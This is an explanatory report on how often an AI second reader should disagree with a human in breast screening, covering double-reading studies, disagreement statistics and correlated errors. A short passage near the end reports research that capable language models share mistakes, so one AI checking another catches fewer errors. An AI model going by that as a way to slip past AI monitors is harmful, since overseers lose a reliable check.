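# How Often an AI Second Reader Should Disagree with the Human It Checks

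## What a second reader does and what counts as a disagreement

Breast screening means X-raying the breasts of women who have no symptoms, to find cancers while they are small and easier to treat. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* reports that in most organised programmes in Europe, two radiologists (doctors who specialise in medical images) read each X-ray image, or mammogram. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that a single reader is the norm in the United States. The second reader is a check on the first. Readers go through hundreds of images a week, nearly all of them normal, and even careful readers overlook things.

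Several countries are now testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems as readers, partly to improve accuracy and partly to ease staff shortages. Britain has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026). Using AI to check a person's reading raises the question of how often it should disagree with that person, which hardly arises when both readers are human.

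### One mammogram, from first read to follow-up

The English programme invites women every three years from the age of 50 until they turn 71. In 2024/25 it screened 2.15 million women aged 45 and over and found 19,291 cancers, or 9 per 1,000, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026). Each woman has four images, two of each breast. A first reader reads the images and either flags the case for further action or clears it. A second reader then does the same. The reading is blinded if the second reader does not know what the first decided. British reporting software lets second readers look up the first decision.

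When both readers clear the case, the woman gets a normal result and another invitation three years later. When one flags it and the other clears it, they disagree, and the case goes to arbitration, where a third expert or a panel looks at the images and decides. Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* that when both readers flag a case, some centres call the woman back at once and others send her case to arbitration too. A programme's arbitration rate can therefore be much higher than its disagreement rate.

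A recall means calling a woman back for more tests, which may include further X-ray views, ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging and, if the suspicion persists, a biopsy. Later checks clear most of the women a reader flags. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for about 201,000 German women whose mammograms two radiologists read without AI. Out of every 1,000 women, about 109 went to a consensus conference (the German form of arbitration, held whenever at least one reader flags a mammogram). The conference recalled 38, doctors recommended a biopsy for 10, and 6 had cancer.

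An interval cancer is one found after a normal screening result and before the next screen is due. England has about 3 for every 1,000 women screened, according to the government guidance *Breast screening*. When reviewers re-examine the earlier mammograms, they find no visible cancer in about 80% of these cases. In another 13% the signs are so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and in 7% most readers would have seen the cancer. So a better human reader could have caught at most a fifth of the interval cancers, and probably fewer.

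### The basic measures

Suppose that a programme screens 10,000 women, that 80 of them have cancer, and that it recalls 400.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 64 | 336 | 400 |
| Not recalled | 16 | 9,584 | 9,600 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all these women who have cancer, here 80 in 10,000, or 0.8%. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the programme recalls, 64 of 80, or 80%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not recall, 9,584 of 9,920, or 96.6%, and the false-positive rate is the remaining 3.4%. The recall rate is the share of all the women who are recalled, 400 in 10,000, or 4%. The positive predictive value of recall is the share of recalled women who have cancer, 64 of 400, or 16%. English services have to meet standards on both recall rate and positive predictive value, and *Guidance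 for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* tells them to find as many cancers as possible while recalling as few women as possible.

The numbers in the table are made up but realistic. In the 306,839 British mammograms that Oberije and colleagues examined, human double reading had a recall rate of 4.4% and a positive predictive value of 18.6%. The same calculations work for a single reader, with that reader's flags in place of recalls.

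The table has far more women without cancer than with it, so one percentage point of false-positive rate equals 99 women, while one percentage point of sensitivity equals less than one. A reader who flags slightly more readily will therefore flag many more healthy women and at best a handful more women with cancer. Disputed cases are also mostly women without cancer, who made up 8,148 of the 8,732 cases that went to arbitration in the study by Warren and colleagues.

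Sensitivity also depends on how long researchers wait before deciding which women "have cancer". Three recent studies give the sensitivity of ordinary human double reading as 91%, 74% and 48%. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) got 91% by counting only cancers that the readers or the AI system found at that screen. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added interval cancers and got 74%. Warren and colleagues got 48% because they also added cancers found at the next screening round three years later, many of which no reader could have seen earlier. It is therefore safe enough to compare two readers within one study, but usually not to compare sensitivities across studies.

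### Two directions of disagreement

Suppose the table now describes a first reader working alone, with an AI system as the checker. The AI system can disagree in two ways, each involving different rows of the table.

An AI-only flag is a case that the human cleared and the AI system flags. It can only come from the bottom row, the 9,600 women whom the reader cleared. Sixteen of them have cancer, so AI-only flags can catch at most sixteen missed cancers. Every other AI-only flag is for a healthy woman. An arbitrator may dismiss it, which takes some time, or uphold it, in which case she comes back for tests she did not need.

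A human-only flag is a case that the human flags and the AI system clears. It comes from the top row, the 400 women the human flagged. Of these, 336 are healthy, and all of them would be recalled for tests if the AI system never disagreed. When it does disagree, an arbitrator can spare some of them the recall. The other 64 have cancer. If the AI system clears one of them and the arbitrator agrees, the programme misses a cancer that the human had found.

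Lehnen and colleagues ran an AI system called Transpara alongside two radiologists for 15,356 German women. The AI flagged ten cancers that neither radiologist did. At least one radiologist flagged another 13 that the AI missed, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type. A programme that dismissed human-only flags as false alarms would have missed those 13 cancers.

The proportions can be very lopsided, though. Eisemann and colleagues counted 8,032 cases that at least one radiologist flagged although the AI system had tagged them as normal. The consensus conference cleared about three quarters of them and recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer. The AI system also showed radiologists 2,233 alerts on cases they had just cleared, and the alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Some of those 204 would probably have come to the conference anyway, since another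 radiologist read the same mammogram. A single disagreement rate combines both groups of cases.

### Disagreeing about the woman and disagreeing about the spot

So far, a disagreement has meant that one reader flags a woman and the other clears her. But two readers can also flag the same woman because of findings at different places in the image. In one such case from Lehnen and colleagues, the AI system gave a woman its highest risk score because of a finding in her right breast, but her cancer was in the left. The researchers sensibly listed this as a miss, even though the AI system had flagged a woman with cancer.

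This matters most for the cancers that a checker is supposed to catch. Warren and colleagues looked at women who later had an interval cancer and found that a Google AI system had flagged 27% of them on the earlier mammogram, but only 16% with the mark in the right place. For cancers found at the next screening round, the figures were 29% and 15%. A flag with the mark in the wrong place may still help, since a recalled woman gets a thorough examination. But an arbitrator who looks at the marked spot, sees healthy tissue and overrules the flag has not made an obvious mistake.

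Studies that count by case alone tend to overstate how many missed cancers an AI reader could catch. Oberije and colleagues, counting by case, report that their system flagged 41% of interval cancers. That is a fair measure of how often the system would have flagged the right woman's case, but it probably overstates how often the system located her cancer.

### The places an AI system can take

Whether an AI system checks a human at all depends on where it enters the pathway.

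In the simplest arrangement, the AI system replaces the second reader. Warren and colleagues tested this on the records of 45,602 women from two London centres, with disagreements in both directions going to arbitration. Oberije and colleagues modelled a more cautious version, in which the AI system's reading stands only if it matches the first reader's. If the two differ, a second person reads the mammogram, as in ordinary double reading, and the case goes to arbitration only if the two people also disagree.

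A programme can also keep both people and add the AI system as a third reader. Lehnen and colleagues did so by sending every case with the top risk score to the consensus conference, along with whatever the radiologists had flagged, and the number of cases for discussion rose from 1,403 to 2,264. In Hungary, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, had an extra radiologist review the cases that double reading had cleared and the AI system flagged. They call these "positive discordant" cases; they are AI-only flags. A third reader of this sort works in one direction. It can rescue cancers and it can add false recalls, but a case that the humans have flagged goes forward whatever the AI system's score. (The German radiologists could see the AI results during the conference, so a low score may have swayed them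 there.)

The safety net is a narrower design, which Eisemann and colleagues studied at 12 German sites. The radiologist reads the mammogram without any marks on it. If she calls it unsuspicious but the AI system has rated it highly suspicious, an alert appears with the suspicious region outlined. She then either changes her mind or rejects the alert, so she is the first to judge the disagreement. The alert appeared in 0.9% of examinations.

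In triage, the AI system sorts mammograms by risk before a human reads them, and the programme gives the low-risk ones less attention, for instance one reader instead of two. Prompts appear during the reading. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes an experiment in which radiologists saw a score for the whole examination and marks on the image, each mark with its own score.

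Replacement, third reading and the safety net check a judgement that a person has already made, whereas triage and prompts help the person form one. The distinction depends on when the human sees the output, not when the computer produces it. The German software scored every mammogram soon after the X-ray, but the safety net hid its alert until the radiologist had committed to a judgement. The same software also did triage, by tagging low-risk cases as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist.

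Because of this distinction, the best trial in the field can't show how often a checker should disagree. In MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women that Gommers and colleagues report, screening with AI had a sensitivity of 80.5%, against 73.8% for standard double reading, with the same specificity. That is strong evidence for using AI in screening, but the AI did triage and supplied prompts, so nobody recorded what the radiologists would have decided without it.

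A British trial called EDITH should come closer. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups among a planned 660,000 women. The first group has two human readers, the second has one human reader followed by an AI system that looks for missed cancers, and the third has an AI system that does triage beforehand. The organisers planned to enrol the first women in May 2026.

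### A rate that somebody chooses

An AI reader gives each case a score, and the programme or the manufacturer chooses the threshold, called the operating point, above which a case is flagged. Lowering it means the AI flags more women, which raises both its sensitivity and its false-positive rate and, in most settings, the number of times it contradicts the human.

Ng and colleagues show how much the disagreement rate depends on the AI system's operating point. In their pilots, the system raised AI-only flags on about 11% of all cases. That was more than the clinics could handle, so they moved to a stricter operating point before live use, and the share fell to 7.4%. Those 1,186 flags led to 48 extra recalls and 11 extra cancers detected. The researchers then calculated that an even stricter setting would have produced 457 flags, 24 recalls and 10 cancers detected among the same women. It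 would have removed more than 60% of the disagreements and missed one of the cancers. Eleven cancers are too few to estimate the trade-off precisely, but a large part of the disagreement at the looser setting plainly had very little benefit.

The right threshold also depends on the AI's role. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* points out that recalling every woman with the top AI score, without a human decision, would result in a recall rate of around 10%, two to four times the normal Norwegian rate. The same threshold might be tolerable if each flag only led to another look.

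In human double reading, how often two radiologists disagree depends on their training, habits and eyesight. A screening programme can't set that rate directly, only shift it slowly. With an AI reader, the rate still depends partly on the quality of the system, the mix of women screened and the first reader's habits. The rest is a choice, and Warren and colleagues expect the staff of each screening centre to have a say in it.

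An AI second reader that never disagreed with the first reader would add nothing, while one that always disagreed would send every mammogram to arbitration, and the programme would again be paying a second human to look at everything. Somewhere in between is an operating point beyond which the false recalls and arbitrators' time from further disagreements outweigh the benefit of the cancers among them. That point depends on the AI system, the first reader and how disputes are settled. The question is where it lies and how often the AI system and the human disagree there.

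## What human double reading has shown

Doctors have checked each other's X-ray readings since the 1940s, first for tuberculosis and later for breast cancer. Their results set the standard that an AI second reader has to meet. They also show that the value of a disagreement depends heavily on how a screening programme handles it.

### Chest X-rays and the discovery of reader error

In the 1940s, cheap mobile equipment let health services X-ray the chests of whole populations, mostly to find tuberculosis. Doctors often had to judge a person without symptoms from one small film. The US Veterans' Administration wanted to know which type of film worked best, so researchers X-rayed everyone in one of its institutions, about 1,200 people, in four formats. Five experts, who had met several times to agree on how to interpret the films, then read them all independently.

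The four formats were about equally good, but Yerushalmy (1947) showed in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* that the readers were inconsistent. From the same 1,256 large films, one expert picked out 56 as suggesting tuberculosis and another picked out 100. All five experts reread these films two to three months later, and one of them had missed on his first reading 22% of the films he called positive on his second. In an editorial printed with the paper, *Evaluating Roentgenographic Techniques*, Weber (1947) passed on a suggestion that at least two people should read every survey film independently until the problem was solved.

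Yerushalmy's figures also show why a second reader should help. Each person had 20 readings (five experts, four formats), and most readings were positive for 62 people. In 21 of them, the signs were so obvious that no expert missed them in any format. For the other 41, a reading had an average chance of about 28% of missing the disease, and the misses were spread more or less at random among readers and formats. If two readers miss such cases independently, the chance that both miss the same one is 28% of 28%, or about 8%.

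That estimate is too optimistic because Yerushalmy counted people as positive only if most of their readings were positive. This left out people whose disease nearly every reader missed, and a second reader would help them least.

The radiologist Henry Garland published a follow-up report in 1949. According to *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (Lysen, 2023), the reports together showed that readers differed from each other in about 30% of cases and from their own earlier readings in about 20%. In the Veterans' Administration study, these figures make sense as shares of the films with signs of disease. They can't be shares of all the films, because even the reader who flagged the most called only 8% of them positive. Two readers can disagree about a third of the people who are ill and still agree about well over 90% of the people they examine, because most people are healthy and their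 films look normal.

Lysen writes that Yerushalmy tested dual reading in 1950 and found that it reduced errors. Yerushalmy also argued that it would pay for itself, since a missed case of tuberculosis cost far more than an extra reading. Studies in other countries mostly had similar results. In the Netherlands, W. R. Griep reported in 1955 that two inexperienced readers together could do as well as two experienced ones.

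Even so, few services adopted double reading. Lysen suggests several reasons. A second reading nearly doubled the workload. Cheaper readers without medical training might have taken on some of it, but radiologists regarded diagnosis as their own job. The experiments also assumed that the two readings were independent, but researchers who studied miners' lungs at Britain's National Coal Board noticed that doctors remembered doubtful films for months. Discussing difficult films together seemed to reduce inconsistency more than reading them separately, and hospitals already held some of these discussions informally.

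*A Controlled Evaluation of Mass Surveys for Tuberculosis and Heart Disease* (Enterline and Kordan, 1958) was the largest of these early comparisons. Doctors re-read 208,555 films from surveys in Los Angeles and Dallas, three to five years after the surveys ended. The first reading had flagged 7,644 films and the second flagged 7,612, so the two sets of readers were almost equally strict, but only 3,974 films were flagged both times. The readings differed on about 3.5% of all films, and on about 65% of those flagged at least once. A radiologist then reviewed the disputed films and upheld the flag on about 86% of those he could check, although he knew that one reader had already flagged each of them.

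The surveys had followed up only the people flagged on the first reading, so the people flagged only on the second reading formed a control group. A second reader could have caught them at the time. After adjustment for age, sex and race, 4.7% of these overlooked tuberculosis suspects had died within two and a half to four and a half years, against 3.1% of the suspects whom the surveys had caught. The difference was only just statistically significant, and better treatment of tuberculosis can't directly explain most of it. Tuberculosis caused only one of the 97 deaths, while diseases of the heart and blood vessels caused almost two thirds.

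### What a second reader adds to mammography

By the 1990s, radiologists were running the same kind of test on mammograms. Relias Media's *Double-reading mammograms may not be better* describes a study at the Medical College of Wisconsin in which pairs of radiologists reviewed 79 mammograms. On average, a second reader raised the true-positive rate by 8% to 14% and the false-positive rate by 4% to 10%. In some pairs, false positives rose considerably more than true positives. The study shows that the benefit depends on who the two readers are, but it is too small to show how double reading works in ordinary screening.

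*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 Dutch screening mammograms, where a flag from either reader was enough for a recall. On their own, the first readers would have recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers added 612 recalls and 82 cancers, increasing recalls by 21% and cancers found by 13%. Most recalls were false alarms, whichever reader made them. Of the women the first reader flagged, 21% had cancer, compared with 13% of those recalled only because of the second reader.

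In the Dutch arrangement, a second reader can add a recall but cannot prevent one. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* describes a Spanish programme that instead sent disagreements to consensus or arbitration. The readers disagreed on 5.6% of 28,636 women. Double reading found 148 cancers, 8% more than the 137 that single reading would have found, and recalled 1,366 women, 3% more than the 1,322 that single reading would have recalled. The programme also asked another 119 women to come back sooner than the usual two years.

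The Spanish researchers also looked at a cheaper plan, with two readers for women attending for the first time and one reader for everybody else. It would have found 138 cancers, only one more than single reading throughout. Ten of the eleven extra cancers found by double reading were therefore in women who had attended before. The numbers are small, but Norway has a similar pattern. Readers there disagreed on 25% of the cancers among returning women and 20% among first-time attenders. One possible reason is that a returning woman's cancer has usually had less time to grow, which makes it easier to overlook.

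The largest English data come from the CO-OPS trial (Changing Case Order to Optimise Patterns of Performance in Screening). *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* reports that the trial included 1,194,147 women at 46 centres between 2012 and 2014. The readers were experts who had to examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year. At 13 centres a third reader settled disagreements, and at the other 33 a group did.

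CO-OPS was designed to study how readers' performance changes as they tire, so its randomisation doesn't show whether two readers are better than one. But the national database recorded each reader's decision, and a team led by Sian Taylor-Phillips used the trial's data to assess the second reader's contribution. Yee reports in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* that double reading with arbitration found more cancers and led to fewer recalls. Recalls fall if the arbitrators dismiss more false alarms from the first reader than they accept from the second.

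Comparisons of this kind use the first reader's decisions to represent single reading, but that reader knew a colleague would look at the same images. A radiologist working alone may flag more cases to be safe, or take longer over each one.

Reviews of the evidence come to a similar estimate. ECIBC, the European Commission's breast cancer initiative, used three studies with 252,240 participants to estimate that double reading with consensus or arbitration finds about six cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about five for single reading. It rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate. It also cites a study with a bigger gap, 3.9 against 2.6 per 1,000, but that study compared double reading of digital images with single reading of film, so the better images may explain some of the difference.

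Some reports instead give the share of cancers on which the two readers disagreed, which is 23% in Norway. This share overstates what a single reader would miss, because in roughly half of those cases the single reader would have been the one who flagged the cancer. The loss would be nearer 12%, and the Dutch figures also give about 12% (82 of 698). *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) found that readers in London disagreed on 57 of 670 cancers. The second reader had flagged 69% of the 57, or about 39, so the first reader alone would have missed about 6% of the total.

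### What became of the disputed cases

The fullest published account of what happens after a disagreement comes from Norway. Two radiologists there score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). If either gives a score of 2 ("probably benign") or higher, they hold a consensus discussion, and they consult a third radiologist if they can't agree. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women who attended screening between 2006 and 2017. The table is calculated from its figures. The last two rows count only women whom the programme did not recall.

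| | Both readers flagged | One reader flagged | Neither flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 14,204 | 35,818 | 437,096 |
| Recalled | 10,970 | 8,810 | 0 |
| Cancers found after recall | 2,327 | 697 | 0 |
| Not recalled | 3,234 | 27,008 | 437,096 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 20 | 97 | 735 |
| Cancers found at the next screen | 34 | 243 | 1,650 |

The readers disagreed about 7.4% of the women. After consensus discussions, a quarter of these women were recalled, compared with 77% of those whom both readers had flagged. Among the women recalled, 8% of those the readers had disagreed about had cancer, compared with 21% of those both had flagged. About one disagreement in 51 led to a cancer diagnosis at that screen.

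The discussions also cleared some women who turned out to have cancer. Among the 27,008 women whom one reader had flagged and the discussion cleared, doctors later diagnosed 340 cancers, 97 between screens and 243 at the next screen. Not all of these were mistakes, since new cancers appear in any large group of women within two years. At the rate found among women whom neither reader flagged, there would have been about 150 cancers. The roughly 190 additional cancers suggest that, in many of these cases, the reader who flagged the woman had good reason to.

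Even 190 may overestimate the number of cancers dismissed in discussion. Martiniussen and colleagues found that the odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high for women dismissed at consensus as for women whom neither reader flagged. But the odds were also 1.8 times as high for women whom the programme had recalled, examined and cleared. Some women seem to have breasts that both look suspicious and carry a higher risk, whatever the readers decide. The study also counted cancers by woman rather than by location in the breast, so some of the later cancers may have been far from the spot first flagged.

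*Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009), an older Norwegian study, covered just over a million screens. Readers disagreed on 5.3% of them, and those disagreements accounted for 23.6% of the cancers found. In the newer data the disagreement rate was about two fifths higher, but disagreements still accounted for only 23.0% of the cancers. Per 1,000 screens, the cancers found through disagreement rose from 1.3 to 1.4. Norway changed from film to digital mammography between 2004 and 2011, and other things may have changed too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of more disagreement. Still, the additional disagreement seems to have helped find few extra cancers.

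In Ireland, Nuala Healy and colleagues studied five years of consensus meetings at one centre. Three to five radiologists attended each meeting, sometimes including one of the original readers, according to Radiology Business. AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* reports that the meetings accounted for 13.5% of the women who came for further tests and 9.4% of the cancers. A woman recalled after a disagreement was about two thirds as likely to have cancer as any other recalled woman. In Norway, a woman recalled after a disagreement was a little over a third as likely to have cancer as one whom both readers had flagged. The Irish radiologists missed eight interval cancers, but the centre kept poor records of them, so the true number may be higher.

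A screening unit in Northern Ireland found one cancer for every 20 disagreements, compared with one for every 51 in Norway. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reports that the unit had 815 disputed cases in 2021 and 2022, recalled 312 of the women and found 40 cancers. A Norwegian reader can start a discussion by calling something probably benign, which brings in many cases that readers elsewhere would pass as normal, so Norway's lower rate doesn't mean that its radiologists are worse.

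### CT scans and other imaging

Outside screening, a second radiologist usually checks a written report rather than a yes-or-no decision about recall. A report on a CT scan (a three-dimensional X-ray) may describe several organs, so the two doctors have more to disagree about. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) reviewed 46 studies of human double reading and found disagreement rates from 0.4% to 22%, depending on the setting. The rate of changed reports was generally high when the second reader was a sub-specialist in one area of the body or one type of disease.

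A high rate of changes mostly shows that the specialist often disagreed with the original report. To know whether a change was right, researchers need results from an operation, a biopsy or a long follow-up. They also need to check whether the new report altered the patient's treatment. Studies of general radiology rarely have that information. They tend to treat the specialist's version as correct, which leaves no way to detect the specialist's errors. Yerushalmy described the same problem in 1947, when he objected to using one type of film as the standard for judging the others.

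Lung cancer screening is an exception, because researchers can find out who later had cancer. In NELSON, a CT screening trial, two readers examined the scans of 7,557 people. If they disagreed, the first reader looked again, and a third radiologist settled any remaining disagreement. Health Imaging's *Radiology* reports that double reading found 2.7% more people with cancer and increased the recall rate by 0.2%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The gain is much smaller than the 13% in the Dutch breast programme, perhaps because lung tumours stand out better on CT scans than breast tumours do on mammograms, so the first reader misses fewer cancers that a second could find.

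### Is a second human reader worth the cost?

Most second readings confirm that a healthy woman is healthy. The European estimate is that second reading finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women. At that rate, a radiologist who did only second readings, at the English minimum of 5,000 a year, would find about five cancers a year that the first readers had missed. At the Dutch rate, the radiologist would find four.

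Many experts think this is worth paying for. European guidelines suggest double reading with consensus or arbitration. Solveig Hofvind and Christoph Lee, who both worked on the recent Norwegian study, wrote in response to the Irish results that radiologists should question the American practice of using a single reader. A Danish team, von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018), tested whether programmes could save money by using one reader for women with low breast density, whose tumours are easier to see. They reported in *Screening mammography* that single reading lowered sensitivity at every level of density.

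Geijer and Geijer warn that a programme has to weigh the benefit of double reading against a considerable number of working hours. Taylor-Phillips and her team found that double reading detects more cancers, but they left open whether the additional ones matter clinically.

The Norwegian data show why this is hard to settle. Cancers that only one reader had flagged were smaller than those that both had flagged (median diameter 11 mm against 14 mm) and had less often spread to the lymph nodes (16% against 24%). A quarter of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts and may never spread, compared with 16% of the cancers that both readers flagged. The second reader probably helps some of these women by catching cancer early, when treatment works best, but leads to unnecessary surgery for others who would never have become ill.

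Readers cleared some women after discussing their disagreement, and some of these women then developed interval cancers. The invasive tumours had a median diameter of 20 mm, and 42% had spread to the lymph nodes. So at least some of the women whom readers disagree about have dangerous disease or soon will. These figures can't show how many, because they leave out cancers that caused no symptoms.

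The Spanish study reports 16 interval cancers after double reading and 27 after single reading, but the second number comes from a model. The difference of eleven equals the number of cancers that single reading would have missed, so the researchers seem to have assumed that all of them would have been found through symptoms before the next screen. None of these mammography studies measured the most important outcome, whether fewer women died.

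The first reader's skill also matters. At Massachusetts General Hospital, Daniel Kopans studied 183,585 screening mammograms that experienced breast radiologists had read and a second radiologist had then quickly checked for anything missed. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the second look raised cancer detection by only 2.5%, with a very small increase in recalls. Experts probably leave less for a colleague to find, but the gain may also have been small partly because the second radiologist did not do a full reading.

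Recall policy may matter even more. In the Dutch programme, which recalled every woman the readers disagreed about, double reading led to about seven and a half additional recalls for each additional cancer found. In the Spanish programme, which had a consensus step, there were four (not counting the women asked to return early). In England, the second reader and the arbitrators together found more cancers and reduced recalls. Martiniussen and colleagues cite earlier research in which double reading raised the recall rate if there was no consensus or arbitration and lowered it if there was.

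Much of the case for a second reader therefore depends on what happens after the two readers disagree. A programme that recalls every woman whose readers disagree follows up every disputed cancer, but also puts many healthy women through tests. One that discusses each disputed case avoids most of those tests, but must pay for the discussion and will send some women with cancer home. In *Review of the Evidence on the Use of Arbitration or Consensus*, Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues searched 601 publications, kept 26, and found a lack of both guidance and evidence on how best to settle disagreements.

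## Why the disagreement rate does not show its value

In Norway, readers disagreed about 40% more often than in earlier years, yet their disagreements led to few extra cancers being found. This can happen because the disagreement rate depends almost entirely on healthy women, who make up nearly everyone screened, while a second reader's main benefit depends on the far fewer women whose cancer the first reader missed.

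### Where the rate comes from

Take only the women who have cancer. Call the human's sensitivity sH and the AI system's sensitivity sA, and let P(both flag) be the share of these women whom both readers flag. The human-only flags are then sH − P(both flag), and the AI-only flags are sA − P(both flag). Adding them gives the share of cancers on which the readers disagree:

P(disagree) = sH + sA − 2 × P(both flag)

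The same formula works for healthy women, with the two false-positive rates in place of the sensitivities. The disagreement rate for the whole programme is an average of the two results, weighted by prevalence:

Disagreement rate = prevalence × P(disagree) for women with cancer + (1 − prevalence) × P(disagree) for healthy women

Suppose again that a programme screens 10,000 women and that 80 of them have cancer. The human and the AI system each have a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 4%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI system is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the human gets wrong. Both readers flag 64% of the cancers (80% of 80%) and disagree on 32%, an average of 25.6 cancers. Among the 9,920 healthy women, both readers flag 0.16% and disagree on 7.68%, or about 762 women.

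The two readers therefore disagree about 787 women, or 7.9% of the total, and almost 97% of those women are healthy. Each reader alone flags half of the disputed cancers, which for the AI means 12.8 of the 16 cancers that the human misses.

Now suppose the AI system catches only a quarter of the cancers the human misses, or 4 of the 16. To keep its sensitivity at 80%, it must flag 60 of the 64 cancers that the human finds. The readers now disagree on eight cancers, four found only by the AI and four found only by the human. If the false positives stay the same, there are about 770 disputed cases, or 7.7%. The disagreement rate has barely changed, but the number of missed cancers that the AI catches has fallen by more than two thirds.

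Counting disagreements would not distinguish these two AI systems, because chance alone can easily move the disagreement rate by half a percentage point in either direction from one group of 10,000 women to the next. Even an AI system that caught all 16 missed cancers would be hard to distinguish from one that caught none. With the same sensitivity and false positives, their disagreement rates would be 7.9% and 7.6%.

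The rate can also change a lot while the benefit stays the same. Suppose the readers' errors on cancers are independent, but half of the AI system's false alarms are for the same healthy women as the human's, perhaps because both mistake some harmless features for cancer. The number of disputed cases falls to about 422, or 4.2%, and the AI still catches 12.8 missed cancers. The arbitrators would have much less work for the same benefit, but a manager who saw the rate fall by almost half might conclude that the AI had become less useful.

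The disagreement rate is more informative in laboratory tests, which often include a much higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does. If half the women in a test had cancer, the AI with independent errors would disagree with the human on about 20% of cases, and the AI that caught only a quarter of the missed cancers would disagree on about 9%. A disagreement rate from such a test is of little use for predicting the rate in ordinary screening, even if the readers behave the same way in both.

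Published accuracy figures are not enough to determine an AI's value as a second reader either, because sensitivities and false-positive rates don't measure how often both readers flag the same case. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, covers seven studies with 447,676 mammography examinations. Five of the studies reported the AI's errors as false negatives or false positives. Two AI systems with identical results on those measures could differ greatly in how many of a radiologist's missed cancers they would catch.

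### Why readers miss the same cancers

Two readers can make the same mistakes without communicating, because the same cases are hard for both. Suppose that 60 of the 80 cancers are too obvious to miss, and that each reader has an 80% chance of missing each of the other 20, which are faint. Each reader misses 16 cancers on average, so the sensitivity is still 80%. But both readers miss any given faint cancer 64% of the time, so on average 12.8 cancers are found by neither. If errors were independent across all 80 cancers, that number would be only 3.2. The AI system therefore catches 3.2 of the 16 cancers the human misses, instead of 12.8.

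The best-known test of this problem comes from software engineering. Engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions from the same specification, running them side by side, and letting the majority decide the output. Reliability calculations assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

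Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with each other, ran every version on a million random inputs, and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

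The shared mistakes involved versions from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Many came from difficult parts of the problem. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form. That angle may be 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point is at the corner, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

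Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had studied one small program and concluded only that extra versions might improve reliability less than they would if the versions failed independently, not that extra versions were useless.

According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), interest in the method has revived because language models have made extra versions much cheaper to write. But language models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, especially if they come from the same developer or are both accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models' errors were more alike, even after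 adjusting for the agreement due to accuracy. Using one AI system to check another could therefore help less than their separate accuracies suggest.

When both readers make the same mistake, no disagreement reveals it. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) tested two automated triage agents on 82,332 cases. Each agent was wrong on a little under 20% of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong on 13.4%. The agents agreed in 57% of the cases that the combined system got wrong. In breast screening, the equivalent is a woman whose cancer both readers miss, so her images never reach an arbitrator.

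### How AI systems learn human blind spots

Another reason AI systems may share human errors is that they usually learn from cases people have labelled. A biopsy can confirm that a suspicious spot is cancer, but somebody has to notice the spot first. If nobody does, the image is unlikely to enter the training data as an example of cancer. It may instead enter as an example of a normal breast, unless the cancer is found later and someone corrects the label.

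Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, adapted two existing AI models to Australian mammograms, using 856 confirmed cancers and 856 normal or benign cases. Screening had found 729 of these cancers, none of them known interval cancers. Experts reviewed the women's earlier mammograms, which two radiologists had read as normal, and judged that the radiologists had missed a visible cancer in about a quarter of them. The models had sensitivities of 83% and 80% for these missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% for cancers that the programme had not missed.

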